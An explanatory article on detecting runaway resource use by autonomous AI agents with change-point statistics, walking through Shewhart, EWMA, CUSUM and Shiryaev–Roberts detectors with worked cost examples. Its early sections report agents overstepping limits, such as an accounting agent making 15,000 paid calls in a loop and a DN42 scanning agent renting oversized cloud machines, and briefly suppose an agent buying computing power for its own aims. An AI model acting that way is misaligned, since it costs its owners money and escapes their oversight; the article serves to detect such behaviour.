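# Detecting runaway resource use by autonomous agents with change-point statistics

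## Runaway spending by agents and the idea of a change point

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each action based on the result of the last one. Nearly every step costs money. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. The agent may also query paid databases, rent machines from a cloud company or pay suppliers from an account its owner has given it access to. Nobody can predict exactly how many steps a task will take, so the owner learns what it costs mostly by watching the charges accumulate. But the owner is often not watching, and an agent can make several paid calls a second through the night.

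Much of the variation in such a bill is harmless, since hard tasks take more steps than easy ones. A runaway is a lasting rise in an agent's resource use that its task does not justify, whatever the cause. Catching one early requires distinguishing a lasting rise from an ordinary expensive hour while the agent is still spending. Factory inspectors faced a similar problem with machines that slipped out of adjustment, and the statistical methods that grew out of their work are called change-point detection.

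### How the bills grow

A global financial-services company had set an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. According to Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, the agent came upon a corrupted null value (a faulty marker for missing data), and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent repeatedly tried to force a correction, and every attempt triggered more paid API calls (requests that a program sends to an outside service). In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a special report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, and Pogorelec (2026) covered it for the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The client is anonymous, so outsiders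 cannot check the figures against an invoice. If accurate, they amount to more than four calls a second, roughly $3 a call and over $800 a minute.

An agent ran up a bill of $6,531.30 without malfunctioning while trying to map DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running the technology of the internet's backbone. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, followed the episode from inside the network. On 9 May 2026 the agent asked the administrators to register it, explaining that its user wanted an index of the network and that its key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire the following week. It rented five virtual machines, each with 48 processors and 192 gibibytes of memory. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, pointed out that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could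 have done the job. The operator had set no spending ceiling and did not require human approval. The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours, and AWS reduced the charge to $1,894. Members of the network may have added to the bill, since Lan Tian lists "gaslighting" the agent and wasting its outgoing AWS traffic among the things that happened that day.

Most overruns are probably more mundane than either of these. In *An Expensive Little Snafu*, the blogger artlu describes asking an agent's harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, to take in one large text file. The model call never completed, so artlu found another way, but the harness kept retrying in the background. Each day the retries used up artlu's daily credits in about half an hour, then billed a pay-as-you-go account for the remaining 23 and a half hours. Artlu found the problem after about a week and a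 couple of hundred dollars in charges.

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) examines public bug reports for evidence of runaway spending by agents. Khan, an independent researcher, started with agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) in January 2026, and kept the 21 that offered a budget or token limit or had an issue title reporting runaway cost. Khan then searched their issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and retained 110 of 167 candidate reports. Each retained report stated a dollar loss or a multiplied token count, described a specific mechanism, or showed that the project's maintainers had acknowledged the problem. Khan counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed overruns in real use, dating from 2023 to 2026. The other 47 are supporting evidence: 28 admissions by maintainers that a budget control was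 missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control, and 5 borderline cases.

A second rater classified the entries without seeing Khan's labels. The two gave the same label in 101 of 113 ratings, or 89 per cent. Given how often each label occurred, two people labelling at random would have agreed about 35 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. Here that is (0.894 − 0.353) / (1 − 0.353), or about 0.84. Khan reports 0.837, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

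That is a strong result, but it applies to four labels (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request). The division into 63 confirmed incidents and 47 supporting entries is a separate editorial grouping that doesn't follow directly from the labels, so the high kappa supports the number 63 only indirectly. Khan also warns that the hardest distinction was between an unfixed bug and a feature request.

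The raters agreed much less on what caused the spending. Khan sorted the entries into eight groups by mechanism, and the second rater did the same without seeing Khan's results, giving a kappa of 0.44. They reliably agreed on only two groups, poor visibility of costs (0.78) and costs multiplied by images and other media (0.65). The counts below cover all 110 entries, including feature requests, and are best treated as approximate.

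| Mechanism group | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Storage amplification | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control in the framework | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

The accounting agent and artlu's harness would both fall under retry loops, the largest group. "Context" in the third row means the text the model reads at each call, including earlier messages, tool results, and documents. In the most extreme entry in that row, a component for observing the agent took in up to two million tokens in one call.

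The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for their users' complaints about overruns. It also omits closed commercial products and reports in languages other than English. To see how much the selection mattered, Khan drew a second sample of 20 projects by popularity alone, pulled 3,461 issues and read 186 of them. Candidate cases turned up in 12 of the 20 projects. This makes it unlikely that the problem is confined to a few badly built tools, although a single rater coded the sample and many of the cases rest on a title and one comment. The share of projects with cases does not measure incidents per agent or per hour of running, and no such rate exists yet. The yearly counts (18, 25, 52, and 15 for the first months of 2026) do not establish a trend, because the number of agent projects grew over the same years.

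The largest loss among the 63 is about $2,150, far below the sums reported in the press. Khan also found no entry in which something stopped the overrun before the user paid for it. Selection again explains part of this, since users whose safeguards worked have little reason to file a bug report.

### Three shapes in the data

For detection, the mechanism matters less than how it changes the measurements of resource use. Suppose the owner measures resource use over each fixed interval or completed step, such as in dollars per minute or tokens per call. On a graph of these measurements, most runaways will look like a sudden jump, accelerating growth or slow drift.

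The accounting agent's spending jumped from its normal rate for reconciliation to more than $800 a minute, presumably within moments of the tool's failure. The DN42 agent's spending also jumped when it rented its machines, but only to about $4.50 a minute if $6,531 is spread evenly over a day.

Resource use accelerates when each step makes the next one use more. Agents are prone to this because many harnesses send the whole task history to the model at every call. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the tenth call reads 20,000 tokens and the hundredth reads 200,000. The total after n calls is 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2, so a hundred calls consume about 10 million tokens, and doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total. Delegation can grow faster still. If every agent starts two helpers, the tenth generation has 1,024 members. The early readings in such a run look normal,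 so it is hard to tell when the trouble began, even afterwards.

Slow drift is an increase small or gradual enough that no single reading looks abnormal. It can start suddenly, as artlu's retries did, but they cost only a couple of hundred dollars over a week, or little more than a dollar an hour. One user in Khan's catalogue lost $235 in four days, about $2.50 an hour, when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got stuck repeatedly condensing its own conversation history. Either increase would be obvious at once on an idle personal account, but on a company account where spending ordinarily swings by fifty dollars from one hour to the next, it would be hidden by the normal variation and would continue until someone looked.

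The shape of a change therefore depends on what is measured and how often, as well as on the event itself. The DN42 agent's decisive act was renting five machines, which barely shows in a count of API calls but is obvious in dollars per hour. Someone who checked the accounting agent's costs once a day would have seen a single very high figure, long after the run was over.

### One shape, many causes

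Stolen credentials produce the same jumps in spending as broken tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who steal a company's credentials and run language models at its expense. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reported that the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes the case of Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia. Someone found a forgotten key in a project Davies had published and used it to send more than 60,000 requests overnight. Measured in dollars per minute, spending would step from a low level to a high one both that night and in the accounting agent's bad hour.

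Legitimate work can also cause a sudden rise in spending. Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio, gave an agent a wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. Churchill (2026) reports in *The token wallet that refilled itself* that the agent spent $1,000 on tokens in a weekend. Churchill regards the arrangement as reckless, but Jenkins considers the efficiency gain worth an occasional surprise of that size. If he is right, this was not a case of runaway spending.

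An agent might also spend money to pursue its own aims, for instance by buying computing power that its task does not need. None of the incidents above is of that kind. The DN42 agent comes closest, since it chose the oversized machines itself, but it did so to carry out its user's request. An agent with other aims would still have to pay the going rate for its machines, and those payments would appear in the readings like any others.

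Spending readings record only amounts and times, so a detector that uses them can establish that spending has changed and roughly when, but not why. Someone has to look at what the money was spent on to determine whether the cause was a fault, a thief, the agent or a heavy workload.

### Baseline, change point and alarm

In an invented example, an agent that sorts customer letters spends 18, 21, 20, 23, 22, 17, 20, 19, 22 and 18 cents per minute over ten ordinary minutes. The mean is 20 cents. The standard deviation, which measures how far readings typically lie from their mean, is 2 cents. The agent's owner calculates it by squaring each reading's distance from 20, adding the squares (36), dividing by one less than the number of readings (9) and taking the square root. The mean and standard deviation make up the baseline, the description of normal use against which the owner judges new readings.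 A minute that costs 26 cents lies three standard deviations above the mean.

After the tenth minute, the agent starts processing part of every letter twice, and the next readings are 25, 24 and 27. The change point is the moment when the readings start to follow a different pattern, here between minutes ten and eleven. The owner can't observe that moment directly and has only the readings. A reading of 25 could still come from an ordinary minute with a long letter in it.

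The owner therefore needs to set a rule in advance, such as raising an alarm at any reading of 26 cents or more. Under this rule the alarm comes in minute thirteen, on the third reading after the change, so the detection delay is three readings. By then the delay has cost the owner 5 + 4 + 7 = 16 cents more than spending at the baseline mean. At the accounting agent's average rate, a delay of three one-minute readings would have cost about $2,500.

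A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. An ordinary minute will eventually cost 26 cents by chance and trigger one. Raising the limit to 30 cents would make false alarms rarer, but then none of the three readings above would have triggered an alarm, and the double processing would have continued. An alarm over Jenkins's busy weekend would not be false if the agent normally used less, because its spending really had changed, even though the owner did not mind. Better statistics can reduce false alarms, but avoiding alarms about welcome changes requires knowledge of the agent's work.

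Late billing data can also delay detection. AWS logs an agent's request for a new machine within minutes, but the machine's cost appears in the billing data about a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). An owner who monitors only the bill will therefore be about a day behind, even with one-minute readings and a perfect detection rule.

### From the factory floor to language models

Rules of this kind date to 1924, when Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Western Electric, proposed plotting measurements from a production line on a chart with limits drawn around the usual level. The limits marked the range of ordinary variation, so only a point outside them was a reason to look for a cause. Because the chart treats each point largely on its own, it is slow to reveal a small, lasting shift. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page addressed this weakness, in a paper on continuous inspection,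 with a method that adds up small excesses over time until the total is too large to attribute to chance.

In June 2026 the statistician Yao Xie proposed watching deployed language models in the same way. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that evaluation before release is not enough, because users, data sources and the models themselves change afterwards, and the operator needs to know whether the system's behaviour has changed with them. Xie's scheme reduces each completed interaction to a score Z. Up to an unknown time κ the scores follow one distribution, F₀, and after it another, F₁. From the scores so far the operator computes a statistic W, and the alarm sounds at the first moment t when W exceeds a limit b:

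τ = inf { t ≥ 1 : W_t(Z₁, …, Z_t) > b }

The operator chooses b to keep false alarms rare while F₀ holds. In the letter-sorting example, Z is the cost of a minute, W is the latest reading, and b is just under the 26-cent limit, because the formula requires W to exceed b.

Xie wrote the article as an invited discussion for *The American Statistician*, and it contains no experiments. Xie has in mind scores for quality and safety, such as how often a model invents facts or refuses requests, rather than spending. But the scheme leaves the choice of score open, and money is easier to measure than truthfulness. The simplest versions of these methods treat readings as independent draws from one distribution. But what a language model does at one step depends on everything in its context, so Xie suggests looking for a change in the distribution of each score given the ones before it. The same caution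 applies to costs, because an agent that has just read a long document into its context will pay for that document again on later calls, even if nothing has gone wrong.

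## Control limits, moving averages and cumulative sums

In the letter-sorting example, the owner's limit of 26 cents lay three standard deviations above the mean. That rule is the oldest change-point detector, and it judges each reading by itself. Two later detectors, the exponentially weighted moving average and the cumulative sum, combine each reading with the ones before it. All three can work from the same input, the standardised reading:

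z_t = (x_t − μ) / σ

Here x_t is the reading at time t, such as the dollars spent in hour t, μ is the baseline mean and σ is the baseline standard deviation. If an agent normally spends $4 an hour with a standard deviation of $1, a $5 hour has a z of 1 and a $3 hour has a z of −1. Standardising lets the owner apply the same limits to an agent that spends cents and one that spends thousands of dollars.

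Factories usually watch for changes in both directions, because a bolt can be too thin as well as too thick. A runaway agent raises spending, so its owner needs only the upward half of each detector. A sudden fall in spending may mean that the agent has crashed, which is worth knowing but does not increase the bill. Ignoring low readings also removes about half the false alarms if ordinary readings vary equally in both directions.

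### The Shewhart limit

Shewhart's rule raises an alarm when z_t exceeds 3. The program stores only the baseline mean and standard deviation. If ordinary readings follow the normal distribution, about one in 740 will exceed the limit by chance.

Amazon recommends a version of this rule to companies that run agents on its cloud. AWS's *Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* advises them to monitor measures including tokens per session, the frequency of tool calls and the cost of each completed task, with a warning at 2σ and a critical alert at 3σ. The recommended tool is CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, CloudWatch trains a model on up to two weeks of past readings, allows for hourly, daily and weekly patterns, and draws a band of expected values. An alarm compares the current value with that band, and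 the customer can set it to go off only when the value is above the band.

For the built-in model, the documentation describes the threshold setting only as a number that makes the band thicker. It gives an explicit formula for customers who prefer to write the rule themselves in PromQL, a query language for monitoring data. The upper limit in that formula is the median of the past 60 minutes plus three standard deviations of the same readings. A reading x therefore breaches the limit when

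(x − median) / standard deviation > 3

This is Shewhart's rule, with the median in place of the mean and a baseline that the program keeps re-estimating.

The built-in model is more elaborate, since it can expect more spending on a Monday morning than on a Sunday night. But it uses past readings only to decide what is normal, and then compares only the latest value with that baseline. Suppose the $4 agent starts to spend $5.90 every hour. Each reading has a z of 1.9, just under the warning level. If the baseline stays where it was, neither of Amazon's alerts will ever fire, and after a week the agent will have spent about $319 more than normal. One reading of 1.9 is unremarkable, but 168 in a row are overwhelming evidence of a change. A Shewhart chart misses that evidence because it discards each reading before the next one arrives. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a 2021 survey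 by Xie, Zou and colleagues, calls this "information loss".

According to AWS's *Create a CloudWatch alarm based on anomaly detection*, a customer can require several recent readings to breach the band before the alarm goes off, for example three of the last five. This rule counts breaches but ignores their size. With a limit of 2, a reading of 1.9 doesn't count, and a reading of 10 counts the same as one of 2.1. Waiting for several breaches prevents alarms over isolated spikes, but it also delays the alarm when spending has really jumped.

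Amazon's guidance also lists fixed multiples as starting points: five times the session average for tokens, three times the baseline rate for tool calls and twice the historical average for the cost of a multi-agent workflow. These are also limits on single readings. For the $4 agent, twice the average is $8, or four standard deviations above the mean, so the multiple is a looser Shewhart limit. AWS suggests a separate monitor on the billing data to catch gradual increases that do not show up in the operational measurements. That monitor covers part of the gap, but billing data is delayed by about a day.

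### The moving average

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, carries one number forward from reading to reading. S. W. Roberts introduced it to quality control in 1959. After each reading the program updates the average E:

E_t = λz_t + (1 − λ)E_(t−1), with E_0 = 0

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.25, the new average is a quarter of the latest reading plus three quarters of the old average. The latest reading has a weight of 0.25, the one before it 0.1875 and the one before that about 0.14. The eight most recent readings carry 90 per cent of the total weight. With λ = 1, the old average drops out and the detector becomes a Shewhart chart.

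An average varies less than the readings that go into it, so its limit can be much lower than 3. If the readings are independent and E has variance v, the update produces a variance of λ² + (1 − λ)²v, because each standardised reading has a variance of 1. After many readings v stops changing. Setting v equal to that expression gives v = λ/(2 − λ), so the limit is

L × √(λ / (2 − λ))

where L is the number of standard deviations the owner chooses. For λ = 0.25 and L = 3 the limit is 3 × √(1/7), or 1.134. The $4 agent would set off the alarm when its weighted average spending exceeded about $5.13 an hour. E varies less than this in the first few readings, since it starts at exactly zero, and some versions of the detector begin with a tighter limit and widen it.

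A small weight averages over more readings, which can help detect smaller shifts but slows the response to large ones. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated the best weight for shifts of different sizes. For detectors that raise a false alarm every 500 readings on average, they recommend a weight of 0.12 to 0.15 for a shift of one standard deviation, about 0.36 for two, and 0.66 to 0.70 for three. They note that the weights then common in the literature, 0.25 to 0.50, suit shifts of about two standard deviations better than shifts of one.

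The moving average can be slower to detect a runaway after a quiet period. Suppose the $4 agent has little to do overnight and spends $2 an hour for eight hours, which lowers E to about −1.8. If spending then jumps to $6 an hour and stays there, E takes six hours to exceed 1.134, compared with three if it had started at zero. An owner who cares only about increases can prevent this delay by resetting E to zero whenever it becomes negative.

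### The cumulative sum

Page's detector, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, has this reset built in. It also stores one number, S:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), with S_0 = 0

The alarm sounds when S_t reaches the threshold h. The program subtracts a constant k, called the allowance, from each standardised reading z before adding it to the sum. During normal operation z averages zero, so the subtraction tends to pull the sum down, and the max keeps it from falling below zero. If the average of z rises above k and stays there, the sum tends to climb.

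The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses k = 0.5 and h = 5 to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The $4 agent's standard deviation is $1, so these values become $0.50 and $5. Every hour, the owner adds that hour's spending to a running total, subtracts $4.50 and replaces any negative result with zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches $5. An agent stuck at $5.90 an hour would add $1.40 to the total each hour and trigger the alarm in the fourth hour.

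The moving average discounts old readings at the same rate whatever their values. A CUSUM gives full weight to every reading since the sum was last at zero and no weight to earlier ones. The period it covers therefore depends on the data, and may be one hour when resource use is normal and several days when a slight excess persists.

### Fifteen hours by hand

To illustrate the moving average, Lucas and Saccucci used a series of 19 simulated readings from earlier work on the CUSUM. The first ten have a mean of zero, and the other nine come from a process whose mean is about one standard deviation higher. Adding 4 to each reading turns the series into hourly costs for the $4 agent. The table shows the last 15 readings, with every detector starting from zero. The agent behaves normally for six hours, and then its average spending rises to about $5 an hour.

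| Hour | Spending | Standardised reading, z (Shewhart limit 3) | Moving average, E (limit 1.134) | CUSUM, S (threshold 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.20 | −0.8 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | $2.80 | −1.2 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | $5.50 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 4 | $3.40 | −0.6 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 5 | $5.00 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 6 | $3.10 | −0.9 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 7 | $5.20 | 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| 8 | $4.50 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
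| 9 | $6.60 | 2.6 | 0.87 | 2.8 |
| 10 | $4.70 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 3.0 |
| 11 | $5.10 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 3.6 |
| 12 | $6.00 | 2.0 | 1.17 (alarm) | 5.1 (alarm) |
| 13 | $5.40 | 1.4 | 1.23 | 6.0 |
| 14 | $5.90 | 1.9 | 1.40 | 7.4 |
| 15 | $4.80 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 7.7 |

In hour 9, for example, z is 2.6. The moving average becomes 0.25 × 2.6 + 0.75 × 0.29, or 0.87. The CUSUM becomes 0.7 + 2.6 − 0.5, or 2.8.

The Shewhart limit produces no alarm because the most expensive hour costs $6.60, which is below the $7 limit. The moving average and the CUSUM both raise the alarm in hour 12, the sixth reading after the change. By then the agent has spent $32.10 since the change instead of the usual $24, so the undetected excess (the total spending above baseline before the alarm) is $8.10. Hour 3, an ordinary hour that happened to be expensive, lifts the CUSUM to 1.0, but a cheap hour follows and the sum returns to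 zero. From hour 7 onwards, there are no cheap hours to cancel out the expensive ones.

Amazon's warning level would have triggered sooner than either of them, because the reading in hour 9 exceeds 2σ. But ordinary, normally distributed readings exceed 2σ about once in 44, so it would give a false warning roughly every other day with hourly readings and more than 30 a day with readings every minute. For a fair comparison, the detectors must have the same rate of false alarms. Lucas and Saccucci did this for the moving average by giving the Shewhart chart a limit of 3.09, and the chart gave no alarm during their 19 readings.

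The change in this example is slightly easier to detect than it would usually be, because the nine readings after it average $5.36, somewhat more than the mean of about $5 in the process that generated them. The moving average and the CUSUM signalled at the same time by coincidence. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* applies both to another simulated series, in which the mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. With both detectors set to the same rate of false alarms, the moving average signals at the tenth reading and the CUSUM at the twelfth. A Shewhart chart again misses the change. In the agent's series, the weight matters less than the earlier recommendations might suggest, since a moving average with a weight of 0.15 and a limit of 0.83 would also have raised the alarm in hour 12.

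All three detectors catch a sudden, large jump on the first reading. If the agent's spending jumped to $20 an hour, that reading would give a z of 16 and, starting from zero, raise the moving average to 4 and the CUSUM to 15.5. The accounting agent that spent over $800 a minute would have set off all three immediately if someone had been metering it by the minute.

### What the CUSUM reveals after an alarm

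An owner who receives an alarm wants to know when the trouble began, so as to look at what the agent was doing at the time. The CUSUM provides an estimate at no extra cost, because the change probably came just after the sum was last at zero. In the table that was hour 6, which is exactly right. The sum also indicates the new level of spending. If it has been above zero for N readings, the estimated mean is

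μ + σ(k + S/N)

which for the agent is 4 + 0.5 + 5.1/6, or $5.35 an hour.

The CUSUM's estimates of when a change began and of the new mean can both be wrong. In the series from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chance run of high readings makes the CUSUM positive at the second reading, and it is still slightly positive when the mean rises after the seventh. The estimated start is therefore six readings too early. Including those six readings lowers the estimate of the new mean to 55.2, when the true value is about 56.5. An owner searching an agent's logs should start at the last zero and read forwards to find the actual change.

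After the owner has tried to fix the cause and restarted the agent, the sum must restart too. Because the repair may not have worked, the textbook chapter recommends starting at half the threshold instead of zero, as Lucas and Crosier proposed in 1982. Suppose the agent repeats the faulty readings from hours 7, 8 and 9. A sum that starts at 2.5 rises to 3.2, stays there for an hour and then reaches 5.3, so the alarm comes in the third hour instead of the sixth. If the repair worked and the agent repeats the readings from hours 1 and 2, the sum returns to zero after two hours without a false alarm.

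### Why the allowance is half the shift

The CUSUM formula also follows from a general way of weighing evidence. Before the change, the agent's hourly costs follow a bell curve centred on $4. Suppose the owner wants to detect a rise to $5, after which the costs would follow a curve of the same shape centred on $5. The height of a curve at a given cost, called its density, measures how probable costs close to that value are. At $6, the $4 curve has a density of 0.054 and the $5 curve a density of 0.242, so a cost of about $6 is roughly 4.5 times as probable if the change has happened as if it has not.

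That number is the likelihood ratio, the density after the change divided by the density before it. A ratio above 1 is evidence of a change, and one below 1 is evidence against it. An hour that costs $3 has a ratio of 0.22. An hour that costs $4.50 has a ratio of 1 because $4.50 is midway between the two centres.

The ratios multiply when readings are independent, so two hours at $6 are about 20 times as probable after the change as before it. Taking the logarithm of each ratio turns the multiplication into addition. A positive logarithm is evidence for a change, and a negative one is evidence against it.

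For a shift of δ standard deviations, the two bell curves have heights proportional to exp(−z²/2) before the change and exp(−(z − δ)²/2) after it. Dividing the second by the first and taking the natural logarithm leaves

ℓ(z) = −(z − δ)²/2 + z²/2 = δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

This is the log-likelihood ratio of a single reading. Divided by δ, it is the standardised reading minus δ/2, which is what the CUSUM adds up when k = δ/2. The allowance is half the shift because a reading at that point is equally likely under both explanations. For a shift from $4 to $5, δ is 1 and k is 0.5. To look for a rise to $6 instead, the owner would set k = 1.

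The sum's drift also follows from the formula. Before the change, z averages zero, so ℓ averages −δ²/2 and the evidence trends downwards. After a shift of exactly δ, z averages δ, so ℓ averages +δ²/2 and the evidence trends upwards. With k = 0.5, the sum gains half a unit an hour on average once spending has risen to $5, so it would take about ten hours to climb from zero to 5. The agent's series took six because its readings happened to be high. If the rise is smaller than k, the sum continues to drift downwards after the change, and only a chance run of high readings will push it over the threshold.

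The derivation works for any two distributions, not just bell curves, because adding up their log-likelihood ratio gives the right CUSUM for them. For example, counts of independent events often follow the Poisson distribution. If an agent's API calls do, and the owner wants to detect a rise from 10 to 20 calls a minute, the break-even point is 14.4 calls, slightly below the midpoint of 15. For costs that don't follow any simple curve, the version with k = δ/2 is an approximation.

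### Why the sum stops at zero

The cumulative sum resets at zero because the owner doesn't know when a change might have started. If the owner knew that any change happened just before hour j, the evidence for it would be the sum of ℓ from hour j to the present, because the data from earlier hours are equally probable whether or not a change came later. Without knowing j, the owner can calculate this sum for every possible j and take the largest. Xie and colleagues describe this as inserting the most likely change point into the log-likelihood ratio.

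The program doesn't need to recompute all those sums each hour. A new reading adds the same ℓ to the total for every earlier starting point, so the starting point with the highest total remains the best of them. If that total becomes negative, the evidence favours no change, and any later evidence for a change will be stronger without those hours. The program can therefore reset the total to zero and start again with the next reading. This gives the recursion S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ℓ(z_t)), where S_t is the total after reading t. Dividing everything by δ, including the threshold, gives the earlier formula with k = δ/2.

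In hour 12 the CUSUM stood at 5.1, and δ was 1, so the readings of hours 7 to 12 are e^5.1, or about 164, times as probable if spending rose to $5 after hour 6 as they are if it stayed at $4. This doesn't mean that the odds of a runaway are 164 to 1, because the procedure chose hour 7 as the starting point that made the evidence look strongest. A detector that runs for months has so many starting points to choose from that some stretch of ordinary hours will eventually look just as suspicious. The owner therefore sets the threshold according to the rate of false alarms it produces.

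Page reached the same rule through the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald had published in 1945. The test is designed to decide between two explanations using as few readings as possible. The tester adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total crosses one of two limits, then accepts the new explanation if it crossed the upper limit or keeps the old one if it crossed the lower. The limits depend on the tolerable error rates, and are about 4.6 and −4.6 for a 1 per cent chance of error in each direction.

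Wald's test stops after one decision, but an agent that is behaving normally today may run away tomorrow. Page therefore started a new test whenever the previous one ended in favour of normality, and set the lower limit at zero so that tests with that result would end as early as possible. The table contains five of these tests. The first four end with the CUSUM at zero, in hours 1, 2, 4 and 6. The fifth begins in hour 7 and ends with an alarm in hour 12.

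The lower limit makes a large difference to the result. Suppose the owner had started a single Wald test in hour 1, with limits of 4.6 and −4.6. The six ordinary hours would have lowered the total to −4.0, just short of the limit for declaring the agent normal. Because the readings after the change would first have had to make up that deficit, the total would have reached only 3.7 by hour 15, leaving the test undecided three hours after the CUSUM raised its alarm. With no lower limit at all, the deficit could grow larger the longer the agent behaved normally. After 1,000 ordinary hours the total would be around −500, and after a rise to $5 it would take about another 1,000 hours to return to zero.

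### The Shiryaev–Roberts alternative

The CUSUM relies on the single most likely starting point. The main alternative adds up the evidence for all of them. Albert Shiryaev proposed it in 1961 and 1963, and Roberts, who had introduced the moving average, arrived at it independently in 1966. Du, Polunchenko and Sokolov (2015), in *On Robustness of the Shiryaev–Roberts Change-Point Detection Procedure under Parameter Misspecification*, present the two detectors as examples of two general ways to draw conclusions from data, maximising and summing. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R uses the likelihood ratio Λ itself, without the logarithm:

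R_t = (1 + R_(t−1)) × Λ_t, with R_0 = 0

The 1 stands for the possibility that the change occurred just before the current reading. For the agent in the table, R is 1.2 in hour 6, 53 in hour 9 and 553 in hour 12. The starting point at hour 7 contributes 164 of that 553, and the other eleven starting points contribute the remaining 389. An owner who is unsure when a runaway began may find it more natural to add up all the possible starting points than to choose one.

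The threshold for R is also unusually easy to choose. As long as nothing has changed, Λ averages 1, so R grows by 1 per reading on average. Du and colleagues show that an alarm at R ≥ A therefore has an average time to false alarm (the mean number of readings until an alarm when nothing has changed) of at least A readings, whatever the two distributions are. With a threshold of 500, the agent's alarm would again have come in hour 12. The guarantee requires the owner to know the distribution of normal costs, since otherwise Λ need not average 1. A threshold that suits one detector cannot be reused for the other, even when both use the same likelihood ratios. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) notes that the two need quite different thresholds to produce the same rate of false alarms.

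## Detection delay against false alarms

With a threshold of 5, the CUSUM raised its alarm in the sixth hour after the $4 agent's spending rose. A threshold of 2.5 would have raised it in the third hour and saved $3.80. But on ordinary hourly readings, the lower threshold produces a false alarm about every three days, compared with one every 39 days for the higher threshold. Any threshold trades detection delay against false alarms, and there is a mathematical limit to how short the delay can be for a given rate of false alarms. An owner who can put a price on delay and on false alarms can calculate which threshold to use.

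### Lorden's problem

A detector that raises an alarm at every reading never misses a runaway, and one that never raises an alarm has no false ones, so neither goal makes sense alone. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, turned the compromise into a precise problem. The owner chooses a number γ (gamma) and considers only detectors whose average time to false alarm is at least γ readings. The best of these is the one with the shortest mean delay in the worst case. If T is the number of the reading that triggers the alarm and ν (nu) is the number of the first reading after the change, the task is to minimise

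sup_ν ess sup E_ν[ (T − ν + 1)⁺ | x_1, …, x_(ν−1) ]  subject to  E_∞[T] ≥ γ

T − ν + 1 is the detection delay, including the reading that triggers the alarm. The plus sign outside the parentheses sets the delay to zero if the alarm comes before the change. E_∞ is the average over data in which no change ever occurs. sup_ν takes the worst case over when the change occurs, and ess sup takes the worst case over the readings before it.

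For the CUSUM, the least favourable history is any that leaves the sum at zero, because the evidence then has to build up from nothing. Bourazas (2026), in the university slides *Statistical Process Control*, notes that the sum spends most of its time at or near zero during normal operation, so the worst case is close to the usual one. A moving average without a reset does worse by Lorden's measure, because its worst case includes a quiet night just before the change. Moshe Pollak later proposed a milder measure, which averages over the earlier readings and takes the worst case only over the moment of the change. Halme and Koivunen (2026) describe both measures in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*.

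Lorden proved that the CUSUM comes close to the best possible delay when γ is large. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that it is exactly optimal for every γ if the owner sets the threshold so that the average time to false alarm equals γ. No other rule has a shorter worst-case delay at the same rate of false alarms. The theorem assumes independent readings and known distributions before and after the change. An owner can estimate the distribution of normal costs from past readings, but seldom knows in advance how large a runaway will be.

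### Why rarer false alarms cost little delay

The best achievable delay depends on how much evidence each reading supplies. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution after the change, f₁, and the one before it, f₀:

I = ∫ f₁(x) log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) dx

I is the average log-likelihood ratio of a reading taken after the change, which is how fast the CUSUM climbs on average. For normally distributed readings whose mean rises by δ standard deviations, I is δ²/2, the upward drift worked out earlier. If an agent's API calls follow a Poisson distribution and rise from 10 to 20 a minute, I is 20 × log 2 − 10, or about 3.9.

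Lorden's result is that for large γ the best worst-case delay is approximately

log γ / I

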